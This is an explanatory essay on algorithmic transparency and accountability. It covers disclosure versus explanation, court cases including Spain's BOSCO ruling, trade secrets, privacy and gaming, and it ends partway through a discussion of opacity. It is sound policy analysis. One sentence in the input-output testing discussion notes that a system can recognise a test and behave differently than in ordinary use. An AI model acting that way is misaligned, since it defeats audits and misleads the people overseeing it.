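# Algorithmic transparency and AI accountability: what it means, whether it is possible, and whether testing can replace it

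## What transparency of an algorithm means, literally and figuratively

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people should be able to see what produced an automated decision if it affects them or if they oversee whoever made it. It applies to any organisation that uses a computer to score, rank or sort people, whether for loans, jobs, parole or a place in a news feed. Brauneis and Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* describes the worry behind it, that a person can fail to get credit or lose a job for reasons she will never know and nobody can articulate.

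People who ask for algorithmic transparency can mean two things. Literally, transparency means that an organisation opens its system's code, data and model to view. Figuratively, it means that the organisation makes purposes and reasons understandable, whether or not anyone outside sees the code. The two requests are nearly the same for a simple system, but an organisation with a complex one can grant either while refusing the other.

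### A lender and its rule

Suppose a lender uses a score to decide on small loans. To calculate it, the lender multiplies the applicant's yearly income, in thousands of euros, by 2 and subtracts 3 points for every month the applicant has been in arrears. It approves the loan if the score is 50 or more. An applicant who earns €28,000 a year and has been in arrears for 4 months scores 56 − 12 = 44, so the lender refuses the loan.

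The lender's procedure is an algorithm, a procedure that turns inputs (income and arrears) into an output (approval or refusal). Computer scientists use the word for a finite, step-by-step method of solving a class of problems. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) points out that writers on governance use it more loosely. It cites a report on "algorithmic transparency" with seven points to address, of which only one concerns algorithms as such; the other six concern data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. The looser usage makes some sense, because an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused will also want to know where the figure of 4 months came from, and the formula doesn't show that.

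In this case the algorithm is a written rule. Somebody at the lender chose the numbers 2, 3 and 50, and an outsider could in principle ask that person why. The lender might instead have used a learned model. It would then collect training data, which are records of past loans showing each borrower's income, arrears and whether the borrower repaid. A training program starts with arbitrary numbers, uses them to predict repayment for the past borrowers, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The final numbers are called weights, and together they form the model, which is one part of the system. People still choose the data, the inputs and the objective function (the quantity that training is meant to minimize or maximize), but nobody chooses the individual weights.

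A system becomes hard to read because of its size and the way its parts interact, not simply because it was learned. A training program could have arrived at 2 and −3, and the result would be the same short formula. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a neural network, a model that passes hundreds of details about each applicant through layer after layer of weighted sums, using millions of weights. Under the rule, one more month of arrears lowers the score by 3 points for every applicant. In the network, the effect of that month may depend on everything else in the application, so that it leads to one applicant's rejection and hardly matters for another, and no single weight stands for arrears. The code is also less informative, because a program that runs a network is largely generic arithmetic and would look much the same if the network recognised handwriting.

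The applicant could still check the calculation by running the network again on the same inputs and getting the same refusal, but could no longer get from the calculation to a reason. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, trace the difference to who specifies the relation between inputs and outputs. People specify it in traditional statistical analysis, whereas a learning algorithm finds it in the data, and its results are then hard to "put into intuitive prose".

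### Why transparency is a means to accountability

A refused applicant wants somebody to answer for the refusal and correct it if it was wrong, and seldom wants the formula for its own sake. This is a demand for accountability, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), deliberately defines narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

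Bovens writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody and yet often secure redress. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence. But some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information and can stop whenever it likes. The obligation matters too, because an actor who is free to give any account, to nobody in particular, is not accountable in this sense.

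The actor in the example is the lender. The formula cannot be an actor because it has no conduct to justify. Suppose the lender only posts its rule on its website. The rule is then fully open, but nobody has to defend the 3 points or answer the applicant's questions, and the lender faces no consequences if the arrears figure was wrong. Bovens makes the same distinction for governments. Freedom of information is a very important prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the information it needs, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the actor.

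Now suppose instead that an ombudsman has full power to question the lender and order redress, but cannot find out how the lender reaches its decisions. The ombudsman would have no basis for judging those decisions. So accountability requires some information, but not necessarily code. A list of refusals with the reasons for each might be more useful.

Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on European Union law, reports three routes from openness to accountability that the public administration scholar Albert Meijer has traced. Openness can give citizens and the media the information to hold an actor to account themselves. It can let them work as a fire alarm, as when a reporter reads the lender's rule, notices something untoward and alerts the regulator. Or it can reduce the need for accountability, because an actor who expects onlookers behaves better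 from the start. The third route seems the weakest on its own. A lender has little reason to fear onlookers who can do nothing to it, so the deterrent probably depends on some forum that can act against the lender.

### Looking through and being told

The word "transparency" comes from optics. Its Latin parts mean "through" and "to appear", and it literally describes something like a pane of glass. Koivisto's *The Digital Rear Window* (2021) separates this literal sense, seeing through something, from the metaphor, in which transparency means access to reliable information. The metaphor draws on a habit Larsson and Heintz describe, of talking about knowing as a kind of seeing. People "clarify" a problem, "shed light" on it, and call a system whose workings they cannot make out a "black box". Because people value knowledge, transparency sounds good even before anyone has said what it consists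 of.

The metaphor of transparency promises what Koivisto (2020), in *Thinking inside the box*, calls "unmediated visibility", a view of power with no interpreter in between, like the view of a street through a window. But power and governance are abstractions and cannot be seen directly. People can show them only through documents, statistics and reports, and whoever produces these chooses what to highlight and what to leave out. Koivisto concludes that the ideal is inconsistent, because it rests on a distrust of representations but cannot do without them. The 2020 paper extends the argument to automated decisions: transparency is "inherently performative", so it cannot deliver the unmediated view that people expect and cannot resolve the black box problem.

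This hardly applies to the lender's formula, which is already a line of text that anyone can read in full without an interpreter. It applies somewhat more to the input, because the "4 months" on file is a record that somebody compiled. It applies fully to the network. The lender can display the table of several million weights on a screen, but the applicant hoped to see why arrears counted against her, and she can't see that reason in the table until somebody constructs a representation of it.

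Strictly speaking, even "literal" transparency of an algorithm is a metaphor, because an algorithm cannot be seen through like a window pane. The term is still useful if it means that code, data or weights are open to inspection. Figurative transparency means that people can understand a system's purpose, logic or reasons, whether or not they can inspect its code and weights.

European lawyers who have studied the EU's AI Act instead draw the line according to who selects the information. Under a logic of disclosure, an institution releases the documents themselves and does nothing more after granting access. Under a logic of communication, it keeps the documents and describes them, so it decides what people hear and with what slant. Only someone with the original documents can find a fact that the institution would have preferred to leave out. These lawyers reserve the word transparency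 for disclosure, and regard the turn to explanation as a respectable way of keeping secrets.

Coglianese and Lehr, who write about American government agencies, divide the subject by the question that the information answers. "Fishbowl transparency" is the public's ability to look inside government and learn what officials are doing. "Reasoned transparency" concerns why they do it. For an algorithm, the fishbowl could hold a good deal:

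- the source code and the objective function
- the specifications and tuning parameters (settings that people fix before training)
- the training data, and the test data on which developers check the result
- any further program that turns a prediction into an action, such as the lender's cut-off at 50

In Coglianese and Lehr's usage, a government gives reasons when it applies principles to the facts it has gathered and shows why it rejected the alternatives. A historian's or journalist's account of the lobbying and private meetings behind a policy does not give reasons in this sense, and neither does a description of how a score depended on its inputs. The lender might justify its rule by saying that it counts arrears because borrowers who have missed payments default more often. Or it might say that the application fell 6 points short, which explains one result under the rule but does not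 justify the rule. Both statements belong to figurative transparency, and an applicant could easily receive one when she wanted the other.

The three ways of drawing the line agree on most cases but not all. Suppose the lender publishes, uncut, an internal memo in which its staff argue for subtracting 3 points a month instead of 2. This is disclosure by the European lawyers' test, since nobody has rewritten the memo for outsiders, but the memo contains reasons. Coglianese and Lehr allow for such overlap. They hold that reasoned transparency always depends on some fishbowl transparency, because a government cannot justify an action without revealing what it did and which facts it relied on.

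### What the refused applicant would receive

Under the written rule, literal transparency gives the applicant the formula, the cut-off and her own entries. She can redo the sum and confirm the 44. She can also work out for herself that either 2 months of arrears instead of 4 or an income of 31 would have brought her to exactly 50. Figurative transparency gives her a letter with much the same content in words, perhaps with a sentence on why the lender cares about arrears. The only differences here are that the letter can include a justification and the formula lets her check the letter.

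If the lender uses a network instead of the rule, literal transparency means releasing a large file of weights, the code that runs them, and the records of many thousands of past borrowers, who may well object. An applicant with the right equipment and skill could then enter her own details and confirm that the model refuses her. This would rule out a refusal that the lender made by other means and blamed on the computer, but it would not tell her what to change to get the loan.

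The figurative package is again a letter, but somebody now has to work out what to put in it. The lender might use a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, or feature attribution, which assigns each input a share in the output. (For the written rule this is trivial, with income adding 56 points and arrears subtracting 12.) Both methods are close to the field of interpretability, which studies how a model computes its outputs or tries to build models that people can follow. The applicant would probably find such a letter more useful than the file. But she would have to take it on trust, since she has nothing to check it against, and this makes the European lawyers' question about who controls the selection a practical one.

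### Transparent to whom

People other than the applicant also have an interest in the system. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, note that developers, users, regulators and the general public have different reasons for dealing with AI systems and need different things from transparency. Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able to scrutinise what they see.

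A regulator cares less about one refusal than about the pattern. If the lender's rule turns away seasonal workers far more often than others with the same record of eventual repayment, nobody could tell from a single refusal letter, even an accurate one. The regulator needs the decisions in bulk, and may also want internal access, which means being able to inspect or run the code, weights and training data as well as send queries. Söderlund argues that enforcement of the EU's data protection, platform and AI laws depends on this transparency towards oversight bodies, while transparency towards individuals remains relevant but is not enough on its own. Most members of the public will never apply to this lender, but they can use a general account of what such systems are for and how often they go wrong, with enough detail for reporters and researchers to test it.

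Courts have to decide how much transparency is enough for the person in each case, and two American cases that Coglianese and Lehr discuss had different outcomes. In Wisconsin, a defendant objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of a risk score whose workings a private firm kept as a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected the objection in 2016 because the firm had published the list of variables and the score rested on the defendant's own answers and public data about his record, so he could check that the entries were accurate. In Houston, nine teachers and their union challenged a school district that used a vendor's secret algorithm to rate teachers and dismiss those with poor ratings. A federal court let their claim go forward in 2017 because, without the equations, source code and assumptions, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge".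 The court did not order the vendor to disclose them. If the jury found that secret scoring violated due process, the district would have to judge its teachers another way.

The lender example shows how the two rulings differ. If the lender's file wrongly records 4 months of arrears instead of 2, an applicant who knows only which inputs the lender uses can catch the mistake, correct it and get her loan, so the Wisconsin standard is enough for her. But if the entries are right and a fault in the program makes it subtract 5 points per month of arrears instead of 3, an applicant with an income of 28 and 2 months of arrears would score 46 instead of 50 and lose the loan. A list of inputs would not reveal that fault. She would need the weights, as the Houston teachers said they did. The Houston ruling was preliminary, however, and Coglianese and Lehr think a school district might still satisfy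 due process by disclosing some information without revealing the trade secrets.

Secrecy was the obstacle in both cases. The Wisconsin tool does not appear to have been a learned model, and it is unclear from the Houston opinion whether the tool there was one. A firm can keep a two-line formula as secret as a neural network, and a contract or court order can require it to disclose either. Complexity is a separate obstacle that would remain even after the firm had disclosed everything.

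### From credit scoring to a policy slogan

The ideal of open government is much older than computers. Aula and Erkkilä trace it to the Enlightenment and to a Swedish law of 1766 that gave the public access to government documents. The law was long an exception in Europe, where bureaucracies were usually secretive. "Transparency" became the usual word for this ideal only recently. Larsson and Heintz found that the number of scientific articles using the term rose from very few before 1990 to almost 7,000 a year by 2018, although a large share of them are in physics and materials science, where the word still refers to light.

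For algorithms, the principle dates to the 1970s, when automated credit scoring spread and put many borrowers in the position of the lender's applicant. Some accounts credit the later phrase "algorithmic transparency" to Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, who wrote about algorithms in the news media in 2016, but American officials and campaigners were using it before then. In February 2015 Julie Brill, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, gave a speech entitled *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*. That April, Computerworld reported on a new office at the commission whose subjects included algorithmic transparency. The commission's chief technologist, Ashkan Soltani, admitted he had "very little insight as to how these algorithms operate". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group,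 began an international campaign for algorithmic transparency the same year, and its president told UNESCO that knowledge of the algorithm was "a fundamental human right", as EPIC (2017) recalled.

Doubts arose almost as quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's short post *Algorithmic transparency* (2016) called the idea "tricky to implement" and noted that Brill had by then acknowledged the difficulty of making algorithms transparent to the public and was urging companies to look for unfair effects themselves. Demand for transparency kept growing, which Aula and Erkkilä attribute to the spread of opaque systems, the power of the large platforms and alarm over surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. By 2019 transparency was the most common principle in a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* still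 found little consensus on what algorithmic transparency is.

The disagreement has settled into four positions. Advocates of disclosure want organisations to open their systems to view because people who know the procedure can expose its biases and challenge its errors, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) sets out. Sceptics raise the impossibility objection, that some systems are too complex or change too fast for anyone to see why they decide as they do, and Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, ask whether opening a black box would be enough even if it were possible. Defenders of reason-giving, including Coglianese and Lehr, hold that an organisation can meet its obligations by explaining a system's purpose, design and basic functioning without releasing all of its code. Proponents of input-output testing would feed a system chosen inputs, or collect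 real ones, and study the outputs. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this as the way to make up for how little a reading of code reveals. Such testing is open to the problem of test recognition, where a system or its operator detects a test and can behave differently than in ordinary use.

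## The case for disclosing code, data and models

The European lawyers who distinguish disclosure from communication argue for opening up systems because an organisation that explains its own algorithm usually has a stake in how the system looks. Readers who had the code, data and model could check the explanation.

The lawyers give the European Central Bank as an example from outside computing. Under pressure to become more open, the bank said that transparency meant releasing information and structuring it so that the public could understand it. This may have helped many readers, but the bank also resisted giving access to raw information, so it kept control over what outsiders learned. The lawyers fear that explanations of algorithms will have the same effect. If an organisation can satisfy a duty of transparency by writing an explanation, it no longer has to open the system, and secrecy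 that it once had to defend becomes normal.

The lawyers accept that most people cannot read code, but argue that journalists, academics, campaigners and courts can understand a system on the public's behalf and contradict the official account where it is wrong. Such people already investigate secret systems, but they have to reconstruct them from outside and can often only guess why two groups get different results. Disclosure would make their work easier and their findings firmer, though it cannot guarantee that anyone does the work, as Bovens noted of freedom of information. The lawyers would blame such a failure on weak accountability rather than on transparency. That is fair as a matter of definition, but it implies that disclosure may achieve little by itself.

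Advocates of disclosure can also argue that much opacity is a choice, like the secrecy in the Wisconsin and Houston cases, and that a legislature or court can reverse it. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, observes that companies tend to treat their algorithms as intellectual property and that tax authorities, police forces and airport security departments are just as secretive.

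### What an examiner could find

De Laat starts from the position that organisations should disclose everything to everyone, then considers which objections justify disclosing less. This covers three phases: collecting the data, building the model and using it. De Laat thinks disclosing only one phase makes little sense for a learned model, because faults in the data become faults in the model, and nobody can judge a decision without knowing how the model behind it was made.

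Suppose the lender from the first section opened all three phases of its neural network to an examiner. The examiner might find that the data included few seasonal workers, or that the lender had recorded only applicants' postcodes when it could have recorded something more precise, so that the model marks down whole neighbourhoods. The examiner might also find data taken from a setting where they meant something else. De Laat cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's example of insurers who bought pharmacies' prescription records to predict health risks. And if people labelled the data, the labels may reflect their prejudices. A university that trained a model on past judgements of who was "fit" for admission would teach it whatever bias against women those judgements contained.

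The records of how the lender built its model would show whether it tested the model on loans outside the training data. A model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly for new applicants. Developers guard against this problem, called overfitting, by holding back perhaps a fifth of the loans for testing. The records would also show which errors the lender cared about. If 2% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 98% of the time but identifies no defaulters. Developers therefore have to decide how much worse it is to miss a defaulter than to refuse a good borrower, and an outsider can dispute that decision. For the third phase, use, the lender would have to explain how far its staff can depart from the model's result and why it chose that degree of automation.

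An examiner could find most of these faults without understanding the model's weights, so disclosure would have some value even for a model that nobody could understand. A later section discusses whether people can understand a learned model once they have it. The inputs alone can matter a great deal. Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told families who tried to contest the results that the algorithm's inputs were inaccessible.

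### BOSCO and the electricity discount

The fullest test so far of the case for disclosure comes from Spain and involves a much simpler system. Poorer Spanish households are entitled to a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. Since late 2017, the electricity companies that grant it have had to check each applicant with BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry responsible for energy. A company enters the details of the applicant and the household, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. BOSCO gives no reason for a refusal unless it could not complete the check, and the applicant has no other way to learn the reason.

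Programmers wrote BOSCO's code from the conditions for the discount in Spanish law, so it is not a learned model. It is much closer to the lender's formula than to the network. The case therefore shows what disclosure can do for a program that applies written rules, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

Rejected applicants began to contact Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid that investigates public bodies. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the Free Software Foundation Europe, a group that campaigns for open code, the BOSCO program automatically rejected one of them, a widowed pensioner, although that status qualified her even if her income was above the usual limit. Civio also objected that the program demanded from large families a form of consent that the law did not require.

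By two different counts, at most about a third of eligible people were getting the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) put the number at 1.1 million out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries, when the previous government had expected 2.5 million. FSFE put it at nearly 1.5 million out of an estimated 4.5 million, compared with 2.4 million under the older scheme. Civio blamed the software, but also the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals. Neither set of figures shows how many people lost the discount because of an error in BOSCO.

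Civio asked the ministry for the source code in 2018 and got no answer, so it complained to Spain's transparency council, the authority that handles freedom of information. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification, the results of the tests on the program and any other documents that showed how it worked, but let it withhold the code, which the council considered protected as intellectual property. A court upheld the refusal in December 2021 and added that disclosure would endanger security. An appeal court agreed in April 2024.

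Since Civio already had the specification, it may seem odd that it spent six more years pursuing the code. The reason is that a specification describes what a program is meant to do. Imagine that the law grants the discount to anyone whose income is under a limit, and also to pensioners of certain kinds whatever their income. The specification repeats this correctly. The programmer, however, makes the program check income first and stop as soon as an applicant fails. Every pensioner above the limit then gets a red flag, and nobody could discover this from the specification, because the specification is right. Someone who laid the code beside the law would see that the program never reaches the question about pensions. (This fault is invented. Nobody outside the government could say in 2019 what had gone wrong with the widow's application.)

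Civio's experience is also partial evidence against the need for code. It revealed in 2019 that BOSCO was refusing eligible people, six years before it won the right to see the code. Complaints from applicants and knowledge of the law were enough to show that something was wrong. But Civio had no way to find the cause, or to learn whether there were other errors that nobody had complained about. Errors can go unreported because a person who gets a red flag without a reason may assume that she does not qualify.

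### Why the Supreme Court ordered the release

Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ended the case with *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, dated 11 September 2025. The court annulled the earlier rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code.

The government's lawyers had argued that BOSCO was only a tool for reaching an administrative decision, which the courts could review like any other. The decision's lawfulness depended on whether it followed the law, not on how the software worked. This is a serious argument, since an applicant who is wrongly refused can win without mentioning code. But it assumes she can tell that the refusal was wrong. The court pointed out that BOSCO in practice decides who gets the discount without stating its grounds, and that the reasoning behind an automated decision lies in the parameters somebody wrote into the program. Applicants had little to put in a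 complaint, and errors were hard to detect.

Errors in such a program also have what the judges called a "multiplier effect". Suppose 100 clerks each decide 10,000 applications, and one of them misreads the rule on widows. She wrongs only the widows among her own applicants, and somebody may notice that her colleagues are granting the discount to people in the same position. A program with the same error applies it to all one million applications. It also treats every widow alike, so there is no inconsistency to reveal the error. That may matter as much as the number of people affected, although the court mentioned only the number.

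The judges concluded from this that a functional explanation by the ministry could not guarantee the transparency that BOSCO required. Without the code, nobody could verify whether the program's instructions matched the legal conditions. This reasoning is close to the European lawyers' argument, and the judges applied it even though the ministry's explanation was detailed and, as far as anyone knew, honest.

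Civio first argued that BOSCO's code was in effect legislation, which copyright does not cover in Spain. Some Spanish legal scholars still favour a similar view, because a program that settles cases in advance functions as a regulation. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this argument and held that BOSCO is a computer program under copyright, as Civio conceded at the hearing. But copyright alone did not justify withholding the code, because Spanish law requires the authorities to weigh each ground for secrecy against the public interest in access. The court found little reason for secrecy. Copyright exists mainly to reward authors and let them recover their investment, whereas the state had written BOSCO itself because the law required it to, and was not selling it. The court added that conditions on access, such as a ban on passing the code on or a duty of confidentiality, could easily reduce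 any remaining risk.

The security argument was harder to answer, because the court had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some risk. An official who ran the ministry's computer systems had said that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw unknown to its makers and exploit it undetected. The attacker might then reach records of applicants' income or disabilities, or learn which of them were victims of gender violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre reported that releasing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

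The court turned the word "any" against the government. If a risk that exists for all software were enough to justify a refusal, no one could ever obtain the code of a public program, and the legislature had not created so absolute an exception. The lower courts had noted the risk without weighing it against anything. The judges also observed that:

- BOSCO's code contains no personal data, so Civio would not receive any applicant's records
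- designers can usually foresee security risks and build the program to withstand them
- outside readers can find flaws that its makers missed, and the prospect of such readers gives officials a reason to be careful
- Spain had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, although that app also handled sensitive information

Engineers have long disagreed about whether openness makes a program safer on balance, and the court did not try to settle the question. It said only that the benefits were possible in the same sense as the harms. It based its decision on weighing the interests on each side. BOSCO has a narrow job, which the government's own lawyers had described as merely auxiliary, and the ministry had not shown any specific danger. The discount, meanwhile, matters a great deal to people who struggle to pay for electricity. A court could well decide differently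 about a program that controlled a power grid.

### What the ruling has produced

The court was more cautious than Civio, which said the judgment applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The court held that transparency about automated decisions "may require, on occasion" access to source code, and it relied on BOSCO's social purpose, its automatic result, the missing reasons and the absence of any independent authority to supervise such programs. An agency whose software gives full reasons, or only advises an official, could argue that its case is different. The ruling also depends on a law about access to public information, so it doesn't help the lender's applicant.

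Access to government source code varies across other European countries. FSFE notes that a 2016 French law counts source code among the government documents that the state must release in certain circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. A Dutch volunteer who asked for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates lost in court.

Despite the order, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year, which made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. The delay fits a wider pattern in Spain. Civio has counted more than a thousand transparency rulings that public bodies failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them in central government. It attributes this to the lack of consequences for ignoring the rulings. Bovens considered such consequences essential to accountability.

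The most recent account, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), describes a €25,000 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund for the next stage. Civio planned to use the judgment in new requests for other algorithms, including some in social security and the public employment services, to record how agencies resist, and to choose two or three cases to take to court. Vink does not mention whether the ministry had handed over BOSCO's code by then, and Civio does not appear to have published any findings from it. The case has therefore established a legal argument for disclosure but not yet the practical proof, which would require someone to find an error by reading the code and the ministry to correct it.

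Even a prompt release of the code would have left some questions open. If the tax records that BOSCO consults give the wrong income for an applicant, even a faultless program will refuse her. Readers would also need assurance that the code they received is the code the ministry runs. They could check by running the released version on a sample of past applications and comparing its flags with the ministry's.

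### Trade secrets

BOSCO was an easy case on intellectual property because the state owned the program. The reasons for copyright that the Spanish court found so weak for the ministry apply in full to a company that has spent money on a model and has competitors who would like to copy it. De Laat points out that this problem also affects much of the public sector, since tax and border authorities often buy their software or outsource the whole task. An agency could therefore have a better excuse for secrecy if it bought a program than if it wrote one, unless the contract gave outsiders access.

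De Laat considers the argument that firms can do without secrecy, as many companies that publish their software do, and need only be better and faster than their rivals. This may be true of some firms, but few believe they could manage it, and de Laat expects that only long political battles would change their practice.

A company's claim of secrecy does not necessarily settle what it must disclose, however. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet, a case about what people may learn about an automated credit score. *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado* says the ruling stops companies from invoking trade secrecy to refuse this information. A study by the Spanish trade union confederation CCOO describes a more limited rule, under which secrecy does not automatically justify refusal and a supervisory authority or court must weigh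 it, so the company cannot decide alone how much to disclose. On that reading, the European court treats trade secrets much as the Spanish court treated copyright. But the European case concerned information about the logic of a decision, and a right to that information is much narrower than a right to code.

### Privacy

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing data but a weak one to publishing code. Civio wanted BOSCO's rules and had no use for the applicants' files. Learned models are harder to disclose because an examiner also needs the training data, which are records of people. The lender's past borrowers, for example, never agreed to have their arrears made public. De Laat expects that published data sets would soon be used for other purposes, given how many companies already make a living by buying and reselling personal data.

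Removing names may not be enough, since a combination of income, postcode and dates can identify a person. Releasing the weights without the data is safer, but some models retain fragments of the records they were trained on. De Laat concludes that the public should not have the data sets, but that individuals should be able to inspect their own entries and oversight bodies should be able to demand the whole database.

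### Gaming

People who know how a system decides may change their behaviour to get the result they want. De Laat's examples include tax evaders who stop making large gifts to charity when they learn that such gifts attract an audit, and borrowers who learn that a lender counts credit card use against them. If enough people do this, the model's predictions get worse.

How much this matters depends on the inputs. De Laat contrasts predictive models with rankings of hotels and restaurants. A hotel that knows guests score it on cleanliness can improve its ranking by cleaning the rooms, which is what guests want. The European lawyers cite a similar point from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that a person who "games" a credit score by paying off an overdraft has become a better credit risk. Likewise, an applicant who knows that the lender's rule deducts 3 points for each month of arrears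 has a reason to pay on time.

The trouble comes from inputs that correlate with the outcome but don't contribute to it. Suppose the lender's network has found that people who apply late at night default more often. If this became known, risky applicants would apply at noon and be just as risky. Rudin's argument suggests that the lender should look for better inputs before it asks for secrecy, and the lawyers give the use of water consumption to detect benefit fraud as a bad example. Other inputs, such as a person's past record, can't be changed. But the objection still applies to the detection of deliberate fraud or terrorism, where investigators often have only indirect signs to go on and the people they are looking for will try to avoid showing them. Researchers have tried to build models that anticipate such evasion, and these filter spam somewhat better than ordinary models, but de Laat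 regards this as a promise for the future.

The objection that disclosure helps people cheat hardly applies to BOSCO. The conditions for the discount are set out in law that anyone can read. A claimant could lie about her household, but the code would help her no more than the law does. The government did invoke a legal exception for inspection and control, where one would expect an argument about cheating, but the court dismissed it because nobody had given any reasons for it.

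Legal scholars have also warned that disclosure could stigmatise people. If the public learned that a model for traffic checks or airport security treated membership of a racial or religious group as a warning sign, members of that group would feel singled out and others might grow more suspicious of them. This seems a weaker reason for secrecy than the risk that people will game the model. The people such a model singles out have perhaps the strongest interest in knowing about it, and secrecy protects the organisation at least as much as it protects them.

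### Full disclosure to oversight bodies only

De Laat proposes full transparency to oversight bodies but not to the public. These bodies would be bound to secrecy and would see the data, the model and how the organisation uses it. People affected by a decision would receive a full explanation of it, and the oversight bodies could help ensure that the explanation was sound. De Laat would begin with algorithms that serve public purposes and perhaps press private companies to follow later. This arrangement answers the objections about privacy, gaming and competition, because the data do not circulate, applicants do not learn which signs to avoid, and rivals see nothing. It also lets the oversight bodies check an organisation's explanations against the system itself.

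The drawback is that accountability then takes place "behind closed doors", as de Laat puts it, and the public has to trust the overseer as it once had to trust the organisation. An overseer has less reason to mislead, but it may lack staff or interest. In Spain, the court noted that no independent authority existed to make sure that programs like BOSCO worked properly, and gave this as one reason why the public needed the code. The closest thing to an overseer, the transparency council, sided with the ministry on the code in 2019. By 2024 it had changed its mind about such requests, and it withdrew from the case before the Supreme Court ruled. The pressure throughout came from refused applicants and a small non-profit, who would have seen only explanations of single decisions under de Laat's scheme.

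De Laat was writing about learned models, however, so BOSCO is not a counterexample to that proposal. The three objections are weak for a public program that applies published rules and holds no personal data in its code, and releasing such a program to the public seems justified unless the authority can point to a specific danger. The objections are strong enough to rule out publishing everything when a company has trained a learned model on personal records, and the dispute is then about who besides a regulator should have access.

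The confidentiality conditions that the Spanish court suggested point to a compromise in which a journalist or watchdog with a good reason could examine a system after promising not to share it. This would let people other than officials inspect the model without giving it to competitors or cheats. But a watchdog bound by that promise might find the faulty line of code and be unable to publish it. It could report that the program leaves out widows, and the public would have to trust that report without seeing the code, though the report would at least come from someone who had not written the program.

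## The case that complex and changing systems cannot be made transparent

A watchdog with full access to a lender's neural network might still be unable to say why the network refused a particular applicant, and the engineers who built it might not know either. Pamuk gives a recent version of this objection in *Beyond Transparency*: learned models can have thousands to millions of parameters, so humans cannot follow the logic of their calculations or make sense of their outputs, which undermines democratic accountability. De Laat takes the milder view that disclosure would make organisations only somewhat more answerable, because sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque by nature.

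The impossibility objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Accountability for a decision requires somebody who can see why the decision came out as it did.
2. With some systems nobody can see this, even with full access to the code, data and model.
3. Therefore transparency cannot secure accountability for the decisions of those systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but so does a stronger one. If accountability always requires somebody who can see why a system acts as it does, and nobody can, then appeals and tests cannot secure accountability either. Most people who raise the objection go on to recommend such measures, so they must hold a weaker first premise, that *transparency* produces accountability only by letting somebody see why the system acts as it does. That premise allows accountability to be secured in other ways.

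### Four meanings of "cannot"

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "cannot" means. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, most people's technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machine learning optimises over very many variables and how humans reason. Each gives "cannot" a different meaning. In a fourth sense, which Burrell did not need, no method could reveal the reasons even in principle.

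Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The students did not see the evidence against them, and Pamuk writes that the lack of information made it "impossible" for the public to understand the policy. But the government could release that information whenever it chose.

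Whether lay people can follow a system also depends largely on policy. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, draw on older research about organisations to distinguish information people can get from information they can use. An agency may open all its files and still not be transparent to people who cannot understand them. Clearer documents would help, and so would the expert readers on whom the European lawyers rely. Pamuk objects that relying on experts gives them power, though many work for private AI companies and answer to nobody. This is a reason to choose and supervise the experts carefully, but in making the objection Pamuk concedes that somebody can understand the system.

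Burrell's mismatch is different because it affects experts too. Philosophers most often cite the definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

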